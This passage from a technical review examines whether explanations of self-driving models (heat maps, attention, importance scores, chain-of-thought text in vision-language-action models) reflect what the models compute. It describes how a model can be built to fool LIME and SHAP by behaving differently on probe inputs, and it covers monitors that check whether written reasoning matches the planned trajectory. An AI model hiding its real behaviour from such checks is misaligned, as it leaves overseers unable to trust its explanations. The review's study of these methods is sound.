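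Nobody has shown that a readable driving system must drive worse, so the modest version of Rudin's claim still stands. These three designs give the stronger version little support, more because trials are lacking than because the designs failed. Kuznietsov and colleagues reach a similar position. They cite Rudin for the view that the trade-off may not exist, and they outline a car with a semantic bottleneck for perception, tree search for planning and a readable safety step after a neural controller, though only as a concept. Their framework allows interpretable functions only "if the interpretable functions meet the performance requirements", which is the point in dispute, or as a fallback when a monitor detects a problem in the black box.

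### Does joint training solve the problem?

Training the explainer and the driving model together seems to offer a compromise, and it can improve the driving. Zablocki and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which agents became more accurate when they predicted an explicit description of the scene alongside their main task. Xu and colleagues had a similar result from predicting reasons for actions. The extra output therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, which removes one objection to building explanations in.

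But the extra output may not show why the model made its decision, as with the car that braked for an amber light while its screen named a pedestrian. Zablocki and colleagues give the same warning about networks that also forecast where other vehicles will go.

Patapati and colleagues take the opposite view, saying that producing the action and the written reason in the same pass through the network "eliminates potential mismatches". Their own system, XYZ-Drive, gives reason to doubt this. It calculates steering and speed from a position in the network's sequence reserved for the action, and starts the written reason from a different position. The training loss they give penalises errors in steering and speed, jerky control and collisions, but has no term for the reason. They report how often the car succeeded and collided, but not whether its reasons were correct. A separate collision predictor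 can also override the network's command, and the written reason then doesn't apply to what the car does.

Joint training therefore mostly changes when engineers build the explainer. A concept bottleneck makes the network calculate its output from the concepts that a person reads, so correcting a mistaken concept can change the output. But the car's steering does not change if an engineer corrects the sentence that XYZ-Drive has written.

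## Do heat maps, attention weights and importance scores show what the model used?

An explanation attached to a driving model can differ from what the model computes, so researchers have to test it. They can't compare a heat map with the right answer, because there is no record of which pixels the network relied on. Instead, they damage the network and check that the map changes, or alter the parts of the input that the map marks and check that the output changes.

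### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

Suppose a heat map for the braking car outlines the pedestrian. An engineer then replaces all the network's learned parameters with random numbers, so the network can no longer tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and makes the map again. If the new map still outlines the pedestrian, the outline never depended on what the network had learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on image classifiers. They randomised the layer nearest the output first and worked back towards the input, making a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest as trained.

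In their other test, they shuffled the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a seven might be labelled "two", and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its pictures and can only guess at new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test only on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

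Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked almost the same as before even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. This method adds up gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies the total by the pixel values. After the model's weights were randomised, the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer related to the original map's, but a photographed bird was still visible. This is because the multiplication gives a black pixel with a value of zero a score of zero whatever the weights are, so shapes in the photograph still appear in the map.

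Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On a street scene, an edge detector would mark pedestrians, vehicles and lane lines, which most people expect a driving network to use. A developer could easily take that picture as confirmation that the network works properly.

Driving papers sometimes cite the study as if it were evidence against heat maps in general. Patapati and colleagues cite it to say that many maps stay the same when weights or labels are randomised, but they don't mention that Grad-CAM passed the test. They also write that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges that the driving policy never used, but they cite a review for this, not an experiment.

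Grad-CAM's pass is only limited evidence that its maps show what the model used. By one of Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures, its maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps have little fine detail to lose. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the weights and the training, so a method that coloured each region by an arbitrary formula based on the weights would pass too.

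*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that failing the weight test can also be misleading, because the result depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one bird on a plain background, trained and random networks may both produce maps of the bird because there is little else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld built pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backprop marked the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked visibly different from those for a random one. A street with a pedestrian, a van and a traffic light is more like these pictures than the photograph of a single bird, so Guided Backprop's failure on photographs might not carry over to driving.

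### Detectors and road segmentation

Self-driving cars need object detectors more than image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on three detectors, using Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each. It did not test Grad-CAM. It examined the maps for 15 detections in everyday photographs and scored each combination of detector and method on six features, such as whether the random network's map still traced edges, with a maximum score of 7.

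| Detector | Guided Backprop, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method. With Faster R-CNN, the Guided Backprop maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop scored perfectly on EfficientDet-D0 because the method differs from plain gradients only at units called ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Its maps are therefore in effect plain gradient maps, which had already passed in 2018.

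Padmanabhan and colleagues are inconsistent about which tests were passed. They report in their results section that every method passed the weight test, but write in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passed both the weight test and the label test. They describe the label test only for a version of SSD trained on sonar images of marine debris, where no method failed. An engineer can conclude from the study that a method needs retesting on each new detector, but not which detector to buy.

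Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, use real driving images from a camera that records 25 bands of light. They review the randomisation tests and report that Grad-CAM passed, but they don't run the tests on their own networks. They also caution that a large network may have layers that contribute very little to its output, so a map could correctly stay the same when those layers change.

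Their own test is a property called conservativeness. A map is conservative if its values add up to the score it explains:

sum of all values in the map = the network's score for the class

Grad-CAM isn't conservative because it averages the gradients over each activation map and sets negative results to zero. In the earlier Grad-CAM example with two activation maps, the finished heat map adds up to 1.5, or 0.7 before the negative values are removed. Neither total would match a "pedestrian" score of 3. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues show algebraically that several methods related to Grad-CAM aren't conservative either. In one of their road images, the averaging made nearly every pixel seem to contribute to the class "road marks". Removing the averaging gave a much more sensible picture, but they warn that a map can look reasonable without being conservative.

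Conservativeness matters for comparing maps from different networks, as Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues wanted to do. But it only constrains the map's total, so a map that gave the entire score to one arbitrary pixel would satisfy it. They eventually abandoned heat maps and looked directly at the numbers entering the network's last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of 32 channels. They found blurred edges in the 25-band network's channels for road markings, which fits its lower accuracy on that class (89.3, against 93.2 for a three-band network).

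### The dispute about attention

Attention weights have an advantage over heat maps because the network calculates with them. But different weights can lead to the same result. Suppose a network represents a pedestrian and a van by one number each, and both numbers are 2. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The first set seems to show that the network relied mostly on the pedestrian, and the second that it relied mostly on the van, but the later layers receive the same number either way, so the car behaves identically.

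In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that this happens in practice. They studied recurrent networks that read text, for instance to judge whether a film review is favourable. They kept the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. The original weights also agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word.

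In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those alternative weights came from a search, not from a trained network. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so it is too easy to find alternatives by changing the weights for one text at a time. They instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while using different attention, which was possible to some extent but harder. They also put the original and new weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped more, which suggests that they had captured something real about the words. On some tasks, however, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as the learned attention, so the weights can't explain much there.

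Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to requiring that an explanation be the only possible one. Attention fails that standard, but it may qualify if an explanation only has to be one reasonable account among several. The looser standard might be enough for a passenger display. An investigator who wants to know whether the car responded to the pedestrian needs the cause, and neither side claims that a high attention weight alone establishes one. The experiments were on text, so attention in a driving network needs to be tested separately.

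### Masking what the driver attends to

Kim and Canny had already run such a test on driving networks in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017). Their network predicts steering from dashboard video and uses attention to weight regions of each frame. They grouped the highly weighted regions into patches, masked one patch at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they removed the patch from the displayed map as spurious.

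Masking some patches with high attention had no effect on the steering. This is the most direct evidence that a driving network's attention map can include regions the network doesn't need, and filtering them out is one way to improve the map. But Kim and Canny's method never masks regions with low attention, so it can't add one that the network responds to. It also masks patches one at a time, so it would discard both the pedestrian and the amber light if either alone were enough to stop the car.

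### A model that drives well and has unreadable maps

CIL++ is an end-to-end network that drives a simulated car using three cameras and a transformer. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, report that even when it drives perfectly, its activation maps are "far from human-readable". In one scene it correctly brakes for a pedestrian, but a person can't tell why from its attention map.

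They trained a new version with an additional penalty:

total error = action error + 10 × attention error

The attention error measures how much the attention in the transformer's last layer differs from a mask of what a driver should watch: vehicles, pedestrians, signs, traffic lights, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. The simulator supplies the masks, and the car doesn't need them after training.

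Driving improved, especially when data was scarce. With four hours of recorded driving, the share of routes the car completed successfully rose from 16% to 65%. With 14 hours, it rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours and harder roads, it rose only from 70% to 73%, but the car broke fewer rules, raising its infraction score from 0.51 to 0.70 (1 means no infractions). The maps became readable too. In the pedestrian scene, the new version also brakes, and its map highlights the relevant objects.

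The better driving suggests that the penalty changed how the network works, not only how its maps look. But Porres and colleagues did not block out any of the highlighted regions to check that they affected the car. The maps look sensible because training forced them to resemble the masks, which include every nearby vehicle whether or not it matters. A parked van on the far side of the road would be highlighted while the car brakes for a pedestrian. Another reason to doubt the maps is that, by the last layer, the transformer has already mixed information between image regions three times, so the numbers at the van's position may partly describe the pedestrian.

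The unreadable map of the original CIL++ isn't evidence of unfaithfulness either, because it may accurately show that the network relied on cues no person would choose.

### Importance scores that disagree

A planner's Shapley values depend on which recorded drives the analyst uses to fill in an absent input, and the finished table doesn't show which drives were used. Two correct calculations can therefore give the same input scores with opposite signs. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, and each extra metre per second adds 0.02 to its planner's braking. If the analyst fills in speeds from city drives that average 10 m/s, the score for speed is 0.02 × (15 − 10), or +0.1, and speed seems to have made the car brake harder. With motorway drives that average 25 m/s, the score is 0.02 × (15 − 25), or −0.2, and the same speed seems to have made the car brake less.

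Methods also disagree because they measure different things. One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values, for example, give different scores when the pedestrian and the amber light are each enough for full braking. A gradient method might give both a score of zero in that case, because a slight change in either would not affect a car that is already braking fully. An engineer who runs all three methods and picks the most sensible-looking table is choosing by plausibility.

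A developer can even build a model whose importance scores look harmless. SHAP and LIME run the model on many artificial inputs, some of which are combinations that never occur on a road, such as a car doing 30 m/s in a parking space. A dishonest supplier could train a planner to recognise such inputs and brake for them according to the distance to the nearest pedestrian, while in real traffic it copied the vehicle in front and ignored pedestrians. The importance table would then put pedestrian distance at the top. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) with models for decisions about criminal defendants and borrowers. The models used race or gender on real cases, but the explanations often pointed to a harmless feature.

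That attack requires intent. The dependence on artificial inputs is there without it, and it affects heat maps as well.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test covers the regions of an image from the highest importance score to the lowest and measures how quickly the output moves away from the original. The braking scene has four regions: the pedestrian, the traffic light, the road surface and the van. One heat map ranks them in that order, and another in reverse. The numbers below show how closely the car's plan matches its original plan, where 1 means identical.

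| Regions covered | Pedestrian ranked first | Van ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve, about 0.28 for the first map and 0.73 for the second. A lower score is better, because covering important regions should change the plan early. An insertion test starts with everything covered and reveals the regions in order of importance, and a higher score is better. With these numbers, the first map's insertion score is 0.73. The deletion test can also detect two causes that are each enough to produce the plan alone, because regions stay covered and the plan changes once both are hidden.

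Both tests are weakened by covering parts of the image, because a driving network is trained on complete camera images and not on streets with a grey patch in the middle. If the car stops braking when the patch hides the pedestrian, the pedestrian may have been the reason for braking. But the unfamiliar patch may also have disrupted the network's output, or it may look like empty road. The opposite error is also possible, since a grey patch in the shape of a person keeps the person's outline, and the car may go on braking for it. Insertion uses even less familiar images, because it begins with ones that are almost entirely blank. Blurring the region or painting in a plausible background makes the images more natural, but the result then depends on what replaces the region. Training the network on covered images would make them familiar, but the test would then apply to a different network.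 Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who ran sanity checks on faithfulness measures and concluded that the measures are unreliable.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, applied both tests to three published end-to-end planners: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. Each receives images from six cameras and outputs a trajectory. Their explanation method divides all six images into small regions and scores a set of regions by two distances:

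score = (change in the trajectory when the set is removed) − (change when only the set is kept)

The two parts can have different weights. With equal weights, if removing the pedestrian and the light shifts the trajectory by 4 m, and keeping only those two shifts it by 0.5 m, the set scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The method first ranks large groups of neighbouring regions, adding the most useful group at each step, and then ranks the regions within each group. Yang and colleagues compared it with RISE, which covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results, and with EAGLE, a slower and more thorough search. They used 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives.

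| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
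| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Yang and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

On insertion for UniAD, Yang and colleagues' method scores 0.041 above RISE and 0.100 below EAGLE, which contradicts their claim that it beats RISE by a wide margin and trails EAGLE by a narrow one on every measure. More importantly, the method searches for regions whose removal changes the trajectory and whose presence preserves it. Deletion and insertion measure exactly that, with the same regions and the same way of covering them, so some of the method's advantage over RISE is built in. The scores do show that a ranking of image regions can track how these planners respond to covered images, but they don't show that it can track how the planners respond to ordinary traffic.

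### Can a heat map predict a bad plan?

Yang and colleagues also tried to use the maps without anyone looking at them. They suspected that a planner is more likely to fail when it depends on very little of what its cameras record, so they reduced each map to three numbers. The first measures how concentrated the scores are over all six images together, the second how spread out they are within each image, and the third how unevenly they fall across the cameras. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict how far the planned trajectory was from the human driver's and whether it would have overlapped with a labelled object, which they counted as a collision.

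The collision results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen plan with a collision than to a randomly chosen plan without one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Planner | Number and layout of objects only | Map statistics | Map statistics, new scenes | Map statistics from RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.611 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.642 |
| UniAD | 0.552 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.651 |
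| GenAD | 0.635 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.728 |

The maps evidently contain information about risk that an object count does not, and this information carries over to scenes the statistical model wasn't fitted on. The correlation with trajectory error was weaker, about 0.3 for each planner. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of new samples they predicted to be riskiest, they caught 40% to 42% of the tenth with the largest errors, about four times what random flagging would catch.

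Ten further facts about the scene, including the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, narrowed the gap. Together they predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.702 for BridgeAD and 0.689 for UniAD, but only 0.477 for GenAD. For UniAD, the car's speed alone correlated with trajectory error at 0.399, making it a better warning of large errors than the three map statistics together, which correlated at 0.299. Combining the map statistics with all ten facts raised the correlation to 0.478, so the maps still added some predictive information.

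It is still unclear whether narrow reliance is dangerous, as originally suspected. Yang and colleagues flipped the sign of each result where necessary so that higher always means riskier, and the published tables therefore don't show whether concentrated or diffuse maps went with the bad plans. Successful prediction also doesn't mean that a map correctly marks what the planner used, because maps might become erratic in confusing scenes, where planners also make mistakes. RISE did worse on deletion and insertion and also predicted collisions less well, which is slight evidence that the maps are faithful.

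All of this work used recordings, so the car never carried out its plan and nobody reacted to it. Each map took about 3 to 21 minutes to compute, so the method can help developers search old drives for problems but is too slow to give warnings during a drive. Yang and colleagues caution against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as proof of safety.

### Results by method

The table below lists the results for each method. A dash means that none of these studies ran the test.

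| Method | Randomised weights or labels | Covering regions for a driving network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Passed on image classifiers | – |
| Grad-CAM | Passed on image classifiers | – |
| Guided Backprop | Failed on image classifiers; depended on the detector | – |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed on image classifiers; depended on the detector | – |
| Attention weights | – | Some highly weighted patches affected steering, others did not |
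| Shapley values | – | – |
| RISE | – | Weakest of three methods on three planners |
| Region search (EAGLE; Yang and colleagues) | – | Better than RISE, on measures close to what the search optimises |

The middle column has no result for a complete driving network, although the weight test would be easy to run on one. An engineer would copy the planner, replace its weights with random numbers and make the maps again, with no new data or retraining. The label test would take more work, because someone would have to train a second planner on recordings matched with the wrong trajectories.

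## Does the written reasoning of a driving model determine what the car does?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, text such as a navigation instruction, and usually the car's recent motion, and outputs both language and a driving trajectory. Researchers call the language a chain of thought when it gives reasons leading up to a decision. In the braking scene, a VLA might write "Stop for the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van" and plan a trajectory that ends short of her. Kim and colleagues added a sentence generator to a finished driving network, but a VLA both writes the sentence and contributes to the trajectory, which suggests that the sentence is the reason the car stopped. Several groups tested this in 2026.

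### How the text can reach the trajectory

A VLA first converts the camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format that its language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then writes text one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. The VLA also produces a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, for example one every half second for three seconds. Some models write these positions as further tokens. In others, a separate component called the action head calculates them from the language model's internal values.

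Many developers have the model write its reasoning first, so that the finished text is one of the inputs to the trajectory. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMMA, a research model from Waymo, writes a four-part rationale before it gives the car's planned positions. AutoVLA also writes its reasoning first, then produces the trajectory as tokens. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a diffusion decoder then turns random noise into a trajectory, using stored internal values for both the images and the sentence. Since the decoder still has the images, it could in principle produce a trajectory without using the sentence.

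Other models produce the text alongside the action. OmniDrive's trajectory planner doesn't receive the reasoning, so editing the text can't change where the car goes. ORION is an intermediate case because its planner receives the internal values of a special planning token, not the written words. DriveGPT4, an early research model trained partly on the BDD-X videos, answers questions about a drive and gives the next speed and turning angle as another answer. Its explanation can affect those numbers only if it is already in the conversation when the model produces them.

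Developers can also use text only in training. The model learns from written reasoning but writes little or nothing when it drives.

DriveGPT4 and EMMA are research models. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo's weights for others to study and has reported driving Alpamayo-R1 in a test car on city streets, but all the experiments described here used recordings or simulators.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, covers 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, 130 of which propose methods. It sorts the methods by what the model does between observing the road and acting. The model may write text, draw a picture or map of what might happen next, run a simulation in internal values that nobody can read, or consult an outside source, such as a database of past drives. Text is the largest of the four groups.

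Text is attractive because people can read it, check it against traffic rules and show it to passengers. Its main problem, according to Tang and colleagues, is its weak connection to the action. The words "trash bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, but a driver steers around both objects in the same way. Tang and colleagues also warn that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action, which would make the text a rationalisation. Their count of groups that use text doesn't show how many have checked that it affects the driving.

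### True, consistent and causal

A driving model's written reasoning can describe the scene correctly, agree with the trajectory, or cause the trajectory, and these three properties are easy to confuse. The table gives three outputs for a car approaching an amber light as a pedestrian steps out, each with only one of the properties. To test whether the text causes the trajectory, an engineer replaces the text, keeps the images the same, and sees whether the model plans a different trajectory.

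| Model writes | Car's plan | Engineer's replacement | New plan | True | Agrees | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian stepping out." | Keeps its speed | "Drive on, the road is clear." | Unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| "Stop because the light is red." | Brakes | "Drive on, the road is clear." | Unchanged | No | Yes | No |
| "Drive on, the road is clear." | Brakes gently | "Stop for the pedestrian stepping out." | Brakes hard | No | No | Yes |

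In the last row, the images lead the planner to brake, and the false sentence makes it brake less hard. The sentence therefore affects what the car does, even though it describes both the road and the plan incorrectly.

The written reasoning can also be true and match the trajectory without causing it. For example, the car may brake because of a traffic light while the text on its screen is about a pedestrian who is also there.

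Letting a model's written reasoning determine what the car does isn't always desirable. If the model wrongly writes that the road is clear, a car whose trajectory depends on that sentence is more dangerous than one whose trajectory depends on only the images.

### Is the text true?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each consisting of a sentence and its trajectory. The model drove in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from recordings of real drives. The researchers counted a sentence as reliable if the images supported its claims, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre.

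They judged 100 of the 150 sentences reliable. The other 50 had at least one of three faults: 43 made a claim that the images didn't support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, and six were incoherent. In one of the 43, the model proposed to keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" when the vehicle was in the next lane. Sentences about routine driving were more often reliable. About 81% were reliable when the model proposed to keep its lane (61 of 75), compared with 38% when it proposed to change lanes (16 of 42).

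Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so their finding that a third of the sentences were unreliable does not estimate the rate in ordinary driving. One annotator made most of the judgements alone, though a second person independently labelled ten of those pairs and agreed on the reliability of nine.

ORION did much worse in simulated scenes that Nguyen and colleagues built in CARLA. In scenes with pedestrians, between 60% and 72% of its texts mentioned something that wasn't there, compared with 3% to 21% for two Alpamayo models. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time. ORION's training data came from CARLA and Alpamayo's came from real footage, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured ORION.

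The written reasoning does at least seem to depend on the images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited recorded drives with an image generator. They removed an object that the model's own reasoning had given as relevant, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. After checking the edits by hand, they had 425 cases across AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. When they ran the models again on the edited images, the new texts no longer mentioned the removed objects as present or relevant.

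### Does the text agree with the trajectory?

Yu and colleagues then checked whether Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories matched the manoeuvres proposed in its 100 reliable sentences. They matched in 74 cases. In the other 26, the trajectory might stay in its lane when the proposed manoeuvre was a lane change, or only slow down when it was a full stop.

Trajectories that disagreed with the model's written reasoning were more often unsafe. The annotators judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories unsafe, but only 2 of the 74 consistent ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 10 disagreed with their sentences. But some unsafe plans matched their sentences, and most of the inconsistent trajectories were harmless.

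A car could run this comparison while driving, but a program finds it harder than a person does. The sentence might be "nudge left", while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of monitor:

- A rule-based monitor turned the sentence and the trajectory into standard labels and compared them. Its F1 score for finding disagreements was 0.38.
- A second monitor gave the sentence and the raw coordinates to an AI model, which scored how well they matched. With four different models as judge, F1 was between 0.56 and 0.62.
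- A lane-aware monitor also gave the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map. F1 rose to between 0.65 and 0.82.

One example shows why the map helped. Alpamayo generated a sentence proposing a nudge to the left around a trash bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of a straight line drawn from the front of the car because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, as proposed.

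The best version found 21 of the 26 disagreements and raised four false alarms. When used to detect danger, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

The trash-bin example is relevant to a more alarming result. Manalu and colleagues took cases in which a model's text specified going left or right, and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model | Data | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" trajectories |
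|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as a coin toss, but that result is doubtful until somebody measures the same trajectories against the lane. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, and they describe no correction for the shape of the road. On a bend to the right, the nudge around the trash bin would count as a contradiction. The error would hardly matter for a full left turn, which is probably what many of AutoVLA's texts described, since its "left" and "right" trajectories ended seven metres apart. The Alpamayo examples in the paper are mostly nudges that a bend can hide. Some of the contradictions are probably real,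 because Manalu and colleagues also inspected trajectories by eye and found cases where the plan didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre.

Timing can produce a similar error. Nguyen and colleagues compared texts and actions only on whether the car should speed up, hold its speed or slow down. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo 1.5's text and action agreed 13% of the time. The low agreement near obstacles arose mostly because the model braked early and was already crawling while its text still said to slow down. ORION scored between 74% and 100% across all scenes and distances, so its reasoning looked more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5's, but the next test reversed that ranking.

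### Does changing the text change the trajectory?

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with text of their own and left everything else the same. As a check, they first put each model's original text back through the same procedure, and the trajectory didn't change at all.

On an empty city street in CARLA, researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 sentences about obstacles that weren't there. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 m on average, and one about a car by 0.39 m. A sentence calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effects built up when the model drove with the false sentence in place at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the sentence about a car had reduced the distance driven by 20.1 m, about a third of the route.

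On a quiet suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its written reasoning described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. In this case, the model's false reasoning seems to have stopped the car.

ORION responded to text too, but apparently not to its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had accompanied braking in one of ORION's own runs and inserted it throughout another run. The distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds fell at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 m. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the distance still fell at 81.4% of steps, by an average of 0.429 m. Repeating the word "depicts" reduced it by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much. Of the texts they wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made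 ORION brake more than usual. ORION's high agreement score therefore reflected a tendency for its text and its driving plan to match, without the meaning of the text producing the plan.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recorded driving, with 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 real events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. A trajectory might shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't, so they also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted its effect:

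effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

If changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "drive on" moves the plan by 0.9 m, and rewording it as "halt for the person crossing" moves it by 0.2 m, the effect of changing the decision is 0.7 m. The table gives the average shift over the whole trajectory, in metres. Decisions marked "rewritten" were changed by another AI model, those marked "negated" were reversed by a fixed template, and those marked "swapped" came from a different scene. The last column shows the result of blanking the cameras.

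| Model and data | Text deleted | Replaced by filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision swapped | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
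| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the written reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler affected AutoVLA and ORION the most. The content of the reasoning mattered much less. AutoVLA's trajectories nearly always matched the decision stated in its text, but reversing that decision barely changed them, so a match between text and trajectory does not show that the text determines what the car does.

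Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three edits that changed the sentence's meaning shifted its trajectory by about half a metre or more, but deleting the sentence had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. One explanation is that the cameras already provide the information in a correct sentence, so the decoder can do without it, but a false sentence can still alter the trajectory.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's plan only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a severe comparison, since losing the cameras would seriously impair the car's driving. The same edit moved the end of the planned trajectory by about 2.1 m, which could make a car stop on a crossing instead of before it. Their measure also ignores direction, so it can't show whether the plan moved as the new text implied. In the CARLA experiment,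 Alpamayo 1.5 did respond as the text implied, slowing the car for texts about obstacles and speeding it up when told to accelerate.

### A benchmark of causal questions

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) came to the most negative conclusion. With help from AI models and human reviewers, they wrote 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes. The questions distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light ahead, from objects that soon could, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and objects that are merely visible, such as a van parked out of the way. The researchers put the questions to ten driving models and three general-purpose models, and also measured how closely each model's planned trajectory matched the human driver's.

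The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the 13 models, question accuracy and planning performance were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate trajectories but ranked seventh on the questions.

Chembu and colleagues also described a change to the scene, such as the light turning red, and asked each model for a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its trajectory suitably in 48.7% of cases.

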